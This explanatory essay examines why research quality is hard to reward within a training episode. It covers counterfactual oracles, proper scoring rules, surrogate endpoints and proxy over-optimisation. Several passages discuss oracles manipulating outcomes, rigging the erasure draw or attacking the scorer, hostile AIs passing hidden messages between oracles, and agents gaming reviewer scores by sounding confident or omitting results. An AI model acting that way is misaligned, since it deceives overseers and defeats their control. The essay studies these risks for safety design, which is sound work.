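# Why the quality of research can rarely be scored within a training episode

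## What a counterfactual oracle needs from a question

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by reward. The system produces something, such as a move in a game, a program or an answer. A scoring procedure gives the result a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training is often divided into episodes, each a single run of the system from a starting point to an end. In Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an episode ends when the system reaches a terminal state, after which a new episode can begin from a fresh start. The algorithm learns from the rewards within the run, so the trainer must have the number ready by the time the run ends.

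A chess game is easy to score because the rules determine who won, but much of what people want from AI, including research, is hard to score. An AI safety proposal for a question-answering system whose answers sometimes go unread gives an unusually clear account of what a task must be like before a machine can score it.

### An oracle that earns its reward unread

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but "still remains potentially dangerous". One reason is that answers change what people do. Suppose an oracle is rewarded for how accurately it forecasts a share price, and traders believe its forecasts. A forecast of a crash then causes the crash and earns the full reward. Training on that reward favours forecasts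 that make readers behave predictably.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle in a 2017 paper, which they revised in 2018. The oracle can earn reward only in episodes where nobody reads its answer.

1. The operators pick a measurable quantity F, say the closing price of a share in three months, and fix how they will measure it.
2. The oracle produces an answer o, which goes into a sealed store.
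3. A random device decides whether the erasure event E occurs. The operators set the probability, perhaps 1 in 100, and nothing the oracle does can influence the draw.
4. If E occurs, no person sees o. The operators wait for F, an automatic scorer compares F with o, and the oracle receives the score S(F, o).
5. If E does not occur, people read the answer and use it, and the oracle receives zero whatever happens next.

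The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 otherwise.

The oracle learns only in step 4 and is useful only in step 5. A commenter points out in *problems with counterfactual oracles* that hiding every answer would make the oracle useless, so some episodes are used for training and others for getting answers. Wei Dai restates the scheme in more modest terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The operators take a random sample of cases, obtain the right answer to each without any influence from the oracle, and train the oracle on the difference between its answer and the right one. Because the sample is drawn after the oracle answers and the oracle cannot predict the draw, it does best by treating every question as one that might be used for training.

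The motive to manipulate disappears for a reason that a little algebra makes plain. The oracle's expected reward is

E(R) = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E].

The first factor is a constant. The second covers only worlds in which nobody read o, so the share price there cannot depend on o. Armstrong (2019) wrote this requirement as an equation in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*. In the notation used here, it is P(F | E, o) = P(F | E, o′) for any two answers o and o′. Because a frightening forecast cannot move the price in an erasure episode, the oracle can raise its score only by being accurate. Everitt and colleagues made the same argument with a causal diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). The diagram has two copies of the world, the actual one and one where no one reads the answer, and the reward depends only on the second.

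This result concerns what the reward encourages, and other dangers remain. Dai lists several, including the risk that training might produce a system that pursues something other than its score in the current episode. In the discussion under his post, Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, which a capable enough system might attack. Anyone who wants to build one of these oracles faces these problems, but the design's requirements for a question are the same whether or not anyone solves them.

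### Why honest reporting pays

So far S has been any formula that compares an answer with an outcome. It has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what they truly expect. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) gives a formal version in which the forecaster reports a whole probability distribution, and the rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score than the true belief. When the report is a single number and the score is negative squared error, the forecaster's best report is the mean. With S = −(F − o)², the oracle's best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that erasure occurs.

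In the share example, suppose the oracle thinks that if nobody reads the forecast, the price has a 25% chance of being 80, a 50% chance of being 100 and a 25% chance of being 140. The expected price is then 105. The table shows what the oracle would earn for each of four different reports.

| Report o | Expected score if erasure occurs | Expected reward with erasure at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | −475 | −4.75 |
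| 100 | −500 | −5.00 |
| 120 | −700 | −7.00 |
| 60 | −2,500 | −25.00 |

Even 100, the most likely price, has a higher expected squared error than 105. The expected squared error is the variance of F, which is 475 here and which no report can reduce, plus the squared distance between the report and 105. This squared distance is the penalty for misreporting. Every proper scoring rule has such a penalty, and Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives its general form, the Bregman divergence between the forecaster's belief and their report.

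The last row is the crash forecast. If an ordinary oracle published 60 and traders sold until the price reached 60, its squared error would be zero, a perfect score. Under the counterfactual reward the same report is the worst of the four. (All these rewards are negative, and an episode without erasure pays zero, so an oracle that could rig the draw would gain by preventing erasure. This is why step 3 has to keep the draw out of its reach.)

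*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises a real objection to asking for E(F | E) at all. Once someone has read the answer, the premise that nobody would read it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world wherever beliefs affect the outcome. This hardly matters for rainfall, but it matters a lot for a share that traders will buy or sell because of the forecast. The paper's alternative is to ask what will happen once the answer is out, which means looking for a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. But there are usually several such forecasts (60 might come true if announced, and so might 110), and choosing among them is a way of acting on the world. The counterfactual oracle avoids that choice, but its answers are sometimes wrong about what happens after people read them.

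### The four conditions

Armstrong and O'Rorke acknowledge that "Will this medical treatment work?" is a useful question for a counterfactual oracle only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Without a test, there is no F for the scorer to compare with the answer. The operators must therefore commit to the trial before they know whether they will need it. If the chance of erasure is 1 in 100, anyone who asks a thousand such questions should expect to pay for about ten trials.

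The reward S(F, o) can be computed only if the question meets four conditions: F has a definite meaning, something records F, the record arrives in time, and F exists in a world where nobody saw o.

The operators must specify the question fully in advance, including the scoring formula. For example, they could ask "What will this share's closing price be on the last trading day of the quarter?" and score the answer by squared error. "Will the company have a good quarter?" is too vague because it doesn't define "good". In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles. In the announcement, *Contest*, he warned entrants that they could not hold long discussions with the oracle to clarify terms. He later told them to decide how long each episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome.

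A request for the "best" forecast has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scoring formula. Gneiting (2009) showed this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. A statistician who knew the process behind the prices forecast the true mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error of the three. Squared error rewards reporting the mean, while absolute error rewards reporting the median.

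The second condition is an automatic source that records the outcome. Armstrong had to remind entrants of this before the deadline because some had sent in questions whose answers couldn't be checked automatically. Tomorrow's highest temperature at a particular weather station passes if the station publishes its readings as data. "How many people in Lyon will dream about the sea tonight?" fails because no instrument records the answer, even though one exists. That answer is the ground truth, which is the fact a score is meant to track, as opposed to anyone's opinion of it.

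The question must also resolve before the episode ends, meaning that its answer is settled and a scorer can use it. In a three-month episode, "How much rain will fall here in the next thirty days?" passes and "Will this bridge still be standing in 2080?" fails. The designers deliberately limited oracles to single episodes to remove any incentive for longer-term manipulation, which is a reason not to simply lengthen the episode. A long episode also brings another danger. One commenter on *Contest* worried that a hostile AI might arise while the operators wait for the outcome and write a message into whatever the oracle is trying to predict, and suggested using only short-range oracles as a precaution. Armstrong's own rule was that someone has to estimate any outcome that is not in by the end of the episode, so the score then depends on that estimate.

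The remaining condition is that the question must resolve without anyone reading the answer. The rainfall question meets this condition too. "How many readers of this answer will change their diet because of it?" fails, because the count is zero in every erasure episode, and an oracle trained on those episodes will correctly learn to say zero. The medical question passes if the doctors running the trial have not seen the oracle's answer, even if they know which treatment it was asked about. Dai makes the same allowance for anyone who prepares the right answers for training. A commenter on his post pointed out that a market question can fail if several groups each run an oracle on the same market and choose at random, and separately, which answers to erase. Hiding one oracle's answer does not hide the others', so similar forecasts may still influence the price.

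### Forecasting, where the conditions can hold

Some real training comes close to meeting all four of these strict conditions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news, such as political decisions and corporate actions. Each episode consisted of one prediction, for which the model saw only articles from before a cutoff date and gave a probability. A second model with access to later news then determined whether the event had happened, and a proper scoring rule computed the reward from the probability and the outcome. The second model never saw the predictions, and the researchers discarded questions it could not settle with confidence.

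The researchers didn't need random erasure, because the events were over before training began and no forecast could alter them. Using past events also removed the wait for answers, although most of these questions resolved within days or weeks anyway. On 293 separate questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better) from 0.247 to 0.179. A model about seven times its size, without this training, scored 0.211. The researchers work for a company that sells this approach to data, and all the questions were binary, but the result is good evidence that a reward of this kind can teach a model something when real events supply the answers.

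*Do Your Own Research* (2026), which also trains forecasting models, draws on prediction markets because few other fields offer so many dated, verifiable answers. Even so, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes outcome rewards for live forecasting as sparse, delayed, and a poor guide to which intermediate steps helped.

When a task fails one of the conditions, trainers usually use a proxy reward, which is computed from something that stands in for the quality they want. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), for example, a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct, meaning that it behaves properly on every input. A verdict of "correct" can be checked only by running tests, so the model also earns the reward whenever it calls a faulty function correct and the tests miss the faults. Another common stand-in is the opinion of a second model. Turtel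 and colleagues point out that such a judge looks again at the information the first model already had and may pass on its own biases, whereas their resolver could look up what happened.

Suppose a laboratory wants to use reinforcement learning to train a research agent, an AI system that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes up what it finds. The laboratory wants the reward to track how good the research is, and at the end of an episode the agent hands over a paper instead of a forecast. To score the paper the way it would score a forecast, the laboratory needs an F that something records, that arrives before the episode ends, and that would arrive even if nobody read the paper. If there is no such F, the laboratory may have nothing left to reward except a person's or another model's judgment of how good the paper looks.

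## Why a research result does not fit the scoring rule, and proposed ways round it

The weather does not depend on the forecast, so F is the same whatever the oracle wrote. A research paper has no such separate quantity to be compared with. People want a paper to be useful, meaning that other researchers test its claims and find them correct, build on its methods, or change what they do because of it. This value, V(o), depends on the answer o itself, and nearly all of it arises through readers.

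In an erasure episode the paper stays in the sealed store, so nobody reads it, repeats its experiments, cites it or adopts its method. A paper that would have founded a new field and a paper of fluent nonsense both get a measured value of zero. The expected reward is then zero for every possible o, so training cannot push the oracle towards better papers.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) trained a simple neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erased episodes, where nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed baseline. When people saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company with a baseline of 6 and a prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network learned to predict the baseline, so its error fell to zero in erased episodes but not when predictions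 were published. The baseline was still a real fact about each company, which existed with or without a prediction. In a research version of the experiment, the baseline would be zero for every paper, and all the value would come from readers.

Somebody has to run a trial to find out whether a compound slows a tumour, even though the truth of the claim doesn't depend on anyone reading it. In the medical example, the operators could arrange the trial in advance because they had named the treatment in their question. A research agent picks its own hypothesis, which is inside the sealed answer, and people can't test a hypothesis they haven't seen. A program could take o from the store, run it or check it, and return a number without showing o to anyone, and under erasure that number is the only thing that can be measured.

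The operators could also give up erasure and let people read the paper. They could then evaluate V(o) again, but the score would depend on how readers react, so the oracle could raise it by being persuasive. Most of the paper's value would also come long after the episode ended.

One entrant in *Contest* found a way to score an oracle's answer without anyone reading it. In an erasure episode, the operators generate a random text of n bits, read it, and decide whether it correctly answers their question. The oracle earns a point only if the random text is judged correct and matches the oracle's answer. The oracle therefore does best by giving an answer that people would accept, though the entrant admits that an answer that would fool them works just as well. In principle the same method could measure the value of a paper. The operators would publish a random text, see what became of it, and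 reward the oracle accordingly if it had written the same text. But the chance of a match is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about one in a million for a 20-bit answer, and a page of plain text takes up roughly 24,000 bits.

The more practical proposals avoid those odds by scoring something other than the value of the oracle's own research.

### Choosing which research to fund

Armstrong's example in *Contest* is a funder who has a million AI safety projects to choose from and doesn't know which would do best. The operators commit to picking two teams at random if an erasure occurs, funding both for a year, and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. Because the operators pick the teams at random and nobody has seen the oracle's choice, the outcome does not depend on o.

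Another entrant generalised this to any list of options. The operators draw one option at random, carry it out, and give the oracle that option's score if it had named the same one. The entry sets the score for a mismatch at minus infinity, which would give every answer the same expected score, but zero would work. With a million teams, the draw matches the oracle's choice on average once in a million erasures, or once in 100 million episodes if erasure happens 1% of the time. The operators could waste far fewer erasures by asking for every team's chance of beating a random rival, then applying a proper scoring rule to the forecasts for the two teams they fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows many questions under a single erasure event.

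This is a sound way to train an adviser, but the people on the two teams do the research and other people judge it. The oracle can at best find the strongest project on the list, and it earns no reward for thinking of one that nobody proposed. The method also uses the judges' opinion after one year as a proxy for the project's eventual value.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a similar question for a low-bandwidth oracle, which can answer only from a short list and so has little room to pass on a dangerous message. This design has no erasure. The operators read the answer, fund both the project it names and a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one. According to the paper, the comparison can be "entirely subjective", so an oracle that understands its users could learn what they want even if they can't define it.

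Once people read the oracle's answer, however, it can again influence the result. Judges who know which project the oracle picked may rate it more highly, and the endorsement could attract better staff. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the option that would score best without the oracle's answer is still the best option after the oracle gives it. A funding question may or may not have this property.

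One *Contest* entry, which uses a list of a million experiments, deals with the judges' bias quite well. The oracle ranks all the experiments by how much practical knowledge each would yield, and a program hides the ranking and picks three at random. Researchers carry out those three, and a panel of independent experts ranks them without seeing the oracle's ranking. The oracle scores only if its order for the three matches the panel's, which would happen one time in six by chance. Hiding the ranking prevents the oracle from swaying the panel, but the oracle is still predicting the panel's opinion.

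In June 2020, Armstrong announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that half of the low-bandwidth prize had gone to William_S for an idea of this type. Researchers with a plan for building a safe AI list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle picks one to pursue. The researchers spend a fixed time on that one and on another chosen at random, then judge which was more useful. In a similar entry, a research team would spend perhaps three months on a paragraph the oracle had picked, then rate its own progress. Its author conceded that this rewards "apparent insight rather than actual insight". The reply was that this would remain a problem until somebody could measure actual insight.

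### Predicting what people would have written

Armstrong thought the best questions for a counterfactual oracle were about what humans would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. Wei Dai won the $350 prize for suggestions of this kind. One of his entries asks the oracle to predict the n best posts from some future period on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers publish. If erasure occurs, the operators wait for the period to end and take the posts with the most reader votes. A machine learning model then measures how similar the predicted posts are to the real ones.

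F exists here because people write the posts whether or not anyone reads the oracle's answer. Human votes determine which posts the oracle should have predicted, and the similarity model measures how close it came. Nobody assesses whether the oracle's posts are any good.

If the oracle wrote a correct solution to a problem that the forum's researchers will not solve for another ten years, the solution would score badly in an erasure episode because none of the year's top posts would resemble it, whereas a post that repeated the year's most popular mistake would score well. A commenter raised this limit about a similar scheme, in which the oracle is scored on how closely it matches an expert's essay, saying that it "only gives you human levels of performance". Dai considered the resemblance to human work part of what made his idea safe, since people would be reading posts much like the ones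 they would have written anyway.

That ceiling is still high, because the oracle would be predicting the best work of a whole community, and readers would have it a year early. They could absorb those posts and then ask for the next year's. In the erasure episodes for that new question, the human researchers would start from what they had just read. If the predictions were good, a field could make many years of progress quickly. Each step would still be limited to what people could do in one more year, and mistakes in one set of predicted posts would carry over into the next.

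Scoring by similarity can also favour a blend of possible outcomes over the most likely one, much as squared error favours the mean. If a field might go in either of two directions next year, the text with the lowest expected distance from the real posts may combine both, and a blend of two papers can be useless even when each would have been valuable. Dai also warned that the oracle might find text that exploits a flaw in the similarity model, and suggested falling back on a simpler measure if that happened.

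An oracle that predicts further ahead could supply more future research, but this also increases the risk of a message from a hostile future AI. Armstrong gave $150 to the entrant cousin_it for pointing out that when oracles' prediction periods overlap, such a message could pass back through decades from one oracle to another. Keeping the periods short and separate as a precaution also limits how much future research an oracle can supply.

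### Letting the human consult the oracle

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, proposed a variant in *Contest* that tries to raise the ceiling. If erasure occurs, a person answers the same question, but may ask the oracle about smaller parts of it. An automated system then measures the distance between the person's answer and the oracle's hidden one. In Hubinger's notation, the oracle M receives the loss

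L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q)),

where M(Q) is the oracle's answer to question Q, H(Q | M) is the answer of a person who can consult M on any question except Q, and d is the distance between the two. A lower loss is better.

For example, a person who is asked why a battery wears out might ask the oracle about the electrodes and the electrolyte separately, then combine what they learn. Training then teaches the oracle to give the combined answer directly, so the next person to consult it has a better assistant and can handle a harder question. This is a form of iterated amplification and distillation, in which a person with AI help produces answers and the AI learns to reproduce them. On questions that break into manageable parts, the oracle might eventually do better than an unaided person could. But the standard is always the aided person's answer, so the oracle scores lower for giving a better answer,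 just as it does for a worse one.

The help also makes the target depend partly on the oracle, and the scoring rule worked because the two were independent. The person can't ask the oracle about Q itself, but every other answer they receive comes from it. One commenter described an extreme case in which the oracle could answer every question with an argument persuading the reader to give that same argument as their own answer. The person copies it, so the distance is zero and the oracle gets a perfect score without providing any information about batteries.

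Dai also worried that the oracle might shape its answers to the smaller questions so that the person's final answer would be easier to predict. Paul Christiano, who developed much of the thinking behind iterated amplification, replied that an oracle that optimized only its score on the current question would have no incentive to do this. An oracle with broader goals would be a problem however the operators arranged the questions.

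Hubinger considered giving the reward only when erasure also hides the answers to all the smaller questions. The person then gets no help from the oracle, so the target is independent again. Dai pointed out that people would have to work through the whole tree of questions themselves. A tree in which each question splits into three, four levels down, has 121 questions. If each had a separate 1% chance of erasure, all 121 would be erased together once in 10²⁴² attempts. Hubinger suggested raising the chance of erasure at each level, but he accepted Dai's point about the amount of human work. Dai asked why the operators shouldn't just let some people think for a while and write down their thoughts, which is what he had already proposed.

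### What training selects for

Hubinger said in his entry that the scheme "doesn't actually work", because nothing guarantees that a trained system will pursue the objective its trainers used. He expected most goal-seeking systems produced by training to care about more than the erased cases. Christiano objected more generally to how people argued about oracles, which was to show that manipulation does not raise the reward and conclude that an oracle seeking reward will not manipulate. He wanted them to ask which systems are possible and which of those the training procedure will find.

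A commenter under Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* illustrated the difference with a procedure that leaves a system unchanged when it succeeds in an episode and scrambles it at random when it fails. Each test concerns only one episode, but after a long enough run the procedure will tend to produce a system that acts now in ways that help it succeed later, because such a system is less likely to be scrambled. The commenter later withdrew the suggestion that this argument applies to common training methods. Another participant said that most algorithms in use are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly.

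This objection also applies to the ceiling on predicting human work. The claim that the reward favours matching people is only about the reward, and a system trained on it might come to understand things that the people it imitates do not. But writing those things down would not raise its score, and the operators could not tell from the score that it had done so. Christiano's objection does not solve the problem with V(o) either. Training finds a system by using the scores, and the scores from erasure episodes contain no information about how useful a paper would have been to its readers.

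### What the human work would cost

Suppose an oracle needs 1,000 scored episodes before its answers are worth reading, and the scorer compares each erased answer with one year's work by one research team. Training then takes 1,000 team-years of human research. The erasure rate changes how many questions the operators must ask, but not the amount of human work.

| Erasure rate | Questions asked | Answers people may read | Human work, in team-years |
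|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 |

Armstrong's funding question doubles the figures in the last column, because each erasure requires funding two teams. The forecasting model described earlier avoided this cost because the answers to its questions were already known from the news.

The operators can't save money by handing the erased question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle might predict the handover, and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Some commenters suggested "erasure insurance", a policy that would pay for the work after an erasure. Insurance would spread the cost, but at a 1% erasure rate a fair premium would still be the cost of a hundredth of a team-year for each question.

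As a running cost, this might be a bargain. Each team-year of work comes with 99 answers that people can use, and if the oracle is well trained, each answer might be nearly as good as a year of a team's research. But the early answers will be poor, and getting past that stage takes both money and time. A thousand teams working in parallel would finish in one year, but they would all be scoring answers from the same untrained oracle. Ten successive rounds of training would take ten years.

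Christiano was more hopeful about human labelling in general. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which relies on the same random sampling, he expected that a sophisticated learner that could also learn from unlabelled data would need few enough labels for the method to be practical. He also thought that secret random selection would usually be unnecessary and that a less demanding method would do. If 20 labels were enough, a large laboratory could afford the 20 team-years. The number of labels matters much more when each takes a year than when it takes a minute, but nobody in these discussions gives evidence of how many an oracle would need to learn to do research.

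Dai's forum question avoids most of the extra work, because the researchers would be writing their posts anyway. Using existing papers takes even less work, as long as the operators can keep them out of the data the oracle is given. In both cases, the oracle still learns to match what people wrote.

### Answers a machine can test

A few entries in *Contest* need no human work once the operators have set the question. One asks for a program that plays a game, and the scorer runs it against a chosen opponent. The oracle earns 1 if its program wins more than half the games and 0 otherwise. The same entrant proposed asking for a proof of an important theorem, which a proof checker would accept or reject. Nobody has to read the program or the proof to score it, so erasure does not prevent scoring.

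These tests can also reward performance beyond human ability. A program can beat players far better than anyone who designed the test, and a valid proof earns full marks even if no mathematician could have found it. The limit is now the test itself. In the game example, a program that wins 51% of its games gets the same reward as one that wins them all, unless the operators choose a stronger opponent or a finer score.

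Another entry, closer to ordinary science, uses records of 100 mice with various cancers, showing which treatment each mouse received five years ago and how long it lived. The operators ask the oracle for a program that predicts how long a mouse will live from a description of the mouse, its cancer and its treatment. The scorer runs the program on all 100 records and rewards accuracy and brevity. Rewarding brevity stops the oracle from submitting a copy of itself, and should also discourage a program that merely memorises the records. The score is available at once because the mice have already died, but it measures only how well the program fits those 100 mice. A cancer researcher would want to know whether the program works for other mice, and eventually for patients. Finding that out takes new animals and people willing to read the program and try it.

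In the examples of the game, the theorem and the mice, somebody decided beforehand that the problem was worth solving, and the machine only has to check whether the oracle solved it. The entrant who proposed the game and the theorem also wanted to let the oracle decide what was worth finding, by asking it to look for new patterns in existing data such as astronomical surveys. A program could confirm that a pattern was real, but the oracle might report endless trivial ones, and the entrant did not know how to judge novelty automatically.

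## When an early measure can stand in for a late result

Once people can read the agent's papers, the laboratory can wait years to learn their value, V(o), or base a proxy reward on something it can measure now. Medical statisticians and economists have worked on the second option for decades because they often have to make decisions before they know who lived longer or earned more.

### What waiting costs

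The laboratory could stretch each episode to five years, or end the episode when the paper is finished and give the reward five years later. Either way, each round of training must wait for the scores from the previous round. The table shows the effect of the delay if one copy of the agent works on one episode at a time and training takes 100 rounds.

| Time until the reward | Scored episodes per year from one copy | Time for 100 rounds |
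|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8,760 | 4 days |
| Three months | 4 | 25 years |
| Five years | 0.2 | 500 years |

Running many copies raises the numbers in the middle column, and so does giving the reward later, since the agent can write other papers in the meantime. Neither shortens the times in the last column.

Trainers also have difficulty working out which of the agent's choices led to a late reward. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 choices in a project, and each contributes equally and independently to the value of the paper. Each choice then accounts for 0.1% of the variation in reward, a correlation of about 0.03. The trainer would need around 4,000 finished papers for a correlation that small to be two standard errors from zero. If luck accounts for half the variation (for example, a rival publishes first or a funder closes a programme), the trainer would need 8,000. Trainers can reduce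 this number by estimating partway through how well a project is going, but that estimate is itself an early measure used in place of a late result.

The laboratory will probably have replaced the agent several times by the time the rewards arrive. It can still use those rewards to train a successor, but they concern papers that the successor might never have written. Old outcomes may be more useful as hindsight labels. For example, the laboratory could train a model judge on the citations of old papers.

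Technology companies have a milder version of this problem. They want to know the long-term effects of their online experiments, but most of these experiments last two weeks or less, according to an industry discussion cited in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025). The simplest workaround, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an autosurrogate, is to estimate the long-term effect by taking the short-run effect on some metric and perhaps multiplying it by a conversion factor.

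### When a surrogate is valid

Statisticians call an early measurement that replaces a later outcome a surrogate. Medical researchers often justified a surrogate by its correlation with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, asked for more than that. Once someone knows a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, the criterion is

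P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Prentice stated the criterion as λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)), where λ is the rate of deaths (or other events) at time t, x is the treatment, and S(t) is the surrogate's history up to that time. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, Y. If the criterion holds, a treatment can affect Y only by changing S.

One of Prentice's examples shows how demanding this is. Researchers testing a breast screening programme might count advanced cancers instead of waiting to count deaths. Their definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, because otherwise screening could save lives without changing the count. It also has to be narrow enough that screening doesn't change a woman's risk of death once she has an advanced cancer, but narrowing the definition makes the first condition harder to meet.

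A surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work as a surrogate when comparing two drugs that lower it, but it would not show the benefit of a cholesterol drug. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the drugs being compared has lethal side effects.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a surrogate that failed. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the study drugs, so by the early measure the treatment was working. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%).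 The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The extra beats were a warning sign, but suppressing them with these drugs did not remove the danger, and the drugs killed people in some other way. Doctors may then have generalized too far from the result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they applied it to heart conditions CAST never studied.

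For a research agent, the treatment is the training. Let S be a reviewer's score for a paper, Y the paper's eventual value, and W whether the agent wrote it before or after a round of training. Prentice's criterion then means that papers with the same score are worth the same on average, whichever version of the agent wrote them. But if the training rewards the score, the agent may learn to raise it in ways that don't make the paper more valuable, such as writing more confidently or leaving out an awkward result. A seven out of ten from the trained version would then be worth less than a seven from the untrained one. A study showing that review scores predicted the value of past papers would not rule this out, just as the link between extra heartbeats and sudden death did not show that the drugs suppressing those beats were safe.

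### Combining several early measures

Prentice's criterion is strict enough that *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls it impractical for most clinical trials. It becomes more plausible with several early measures, since one may capture an effect that another misses. Athey and colleagues combine them into a surrogate index, which is the outcome one would predict from the early measures s and a person's background characteristics x:

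μ(s, x) = E(Y | S = s, X = x).

The method needs two sets of data. In the first, from an experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and everyone's early measures. In the second, they know the early measures and the final outcome but not who received the treatment. They use the second to estimate how the early measures predict the outcome, then apply that relationship to the early measures in the experiment. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, and older records show that each extra point raises the predicted graduation rate by 0.4 percentage points for maths and 0.2 for reading. The estimated effect of smaller classes on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 percentage points.

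This gives the right answer under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as randomly assigned once the researchers control for background characteristics. The early measures must jointly meet Prentice's criterion. They must also predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

"The Surrogate Index" tests its method on a job-training programme in California that had followed people for nine years. It sets aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and builds the index from data on 13,725 people at three other sites. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare receipt, the index came close to the real effect in Riverside, a rise of 6.4 percentage points in average employment. This was an easier test than predicting the value of research, because the outcome was an average over 36 quarters that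 included the first six, and because early employment is the same kind of thing as later employment.

Athey and colleagues prove that if the criterion fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data alone cannot rule out any value for the true effect. Researchers also cannot use data split in this way to test whether the criterion holds. Athey and colleagues' remedy is to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies. To build its own, a research laboratory would need many past changes to how people do research, each with years of follow-up.

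The index can also be biased when a hidden cause affects both the early measures and the late result. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this leads to overestimates of long-term effects, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention. In research, a famous laboratory's name might bring a paper both better reviews and more readers. Estimates from past records would then exaggerate how many readers a paper gains from better reviews.

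Even so, a surrogate index can be much better than raw early numbers. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding which customers to target. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months of revenue.

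Comparability is probably the hardest assumption to defend for an AI agent, because the records would come from papers written by people. A thorough literature review and careful figures take a person weeks, so they are some evidence that the author took care over the rest of the work. An agent can produce both in minutes whether or not its experiment was sound.

### Selecting with a weak proxy

A proxy can also be weak even when no one games it. Suppose an agent drafts 100 papers and the laboratory keeps the one with the highest review score. Suppose also that scores and true values are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. A paper with score p then has an expected true value of 0.3p. The highest of 100 independent scores averages about 2.5, so the chosen paper has an expected true value of about 0.75. If the laboratory could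 see the true values, it would pick a paper at about 2.5. With the review score, it picks a paper of below-average value about one time in five.

| Papers to choose from | Picking by true value | Picking by a proxy with correlation 0.3 | Picking by a proxy with correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.92 |

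Doubling the correlation while keeping 100 papers helps slightly more than raising the number of papers to a million. The laboratory would need more than ten quadrillion papers to reach an expected value of 2.5 with the weaker proxy.

The winning score also overstates how much the laboratory has gained. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a proxy that equals the true value V plus independent normal noise Z. The share of the apparent gain that is real is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)). If the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.3, this share is 9%, so a winning paper that appears to be 8.4 points better than average is really about 0.75 points better.

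### When more optimisation makes things worse

In this model the true value never falls as the laboratory selects harder, but in practice it can. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured this in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models to match its preferences, then optimised answers to score well on the proxy models while tracking the gold model's score. They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

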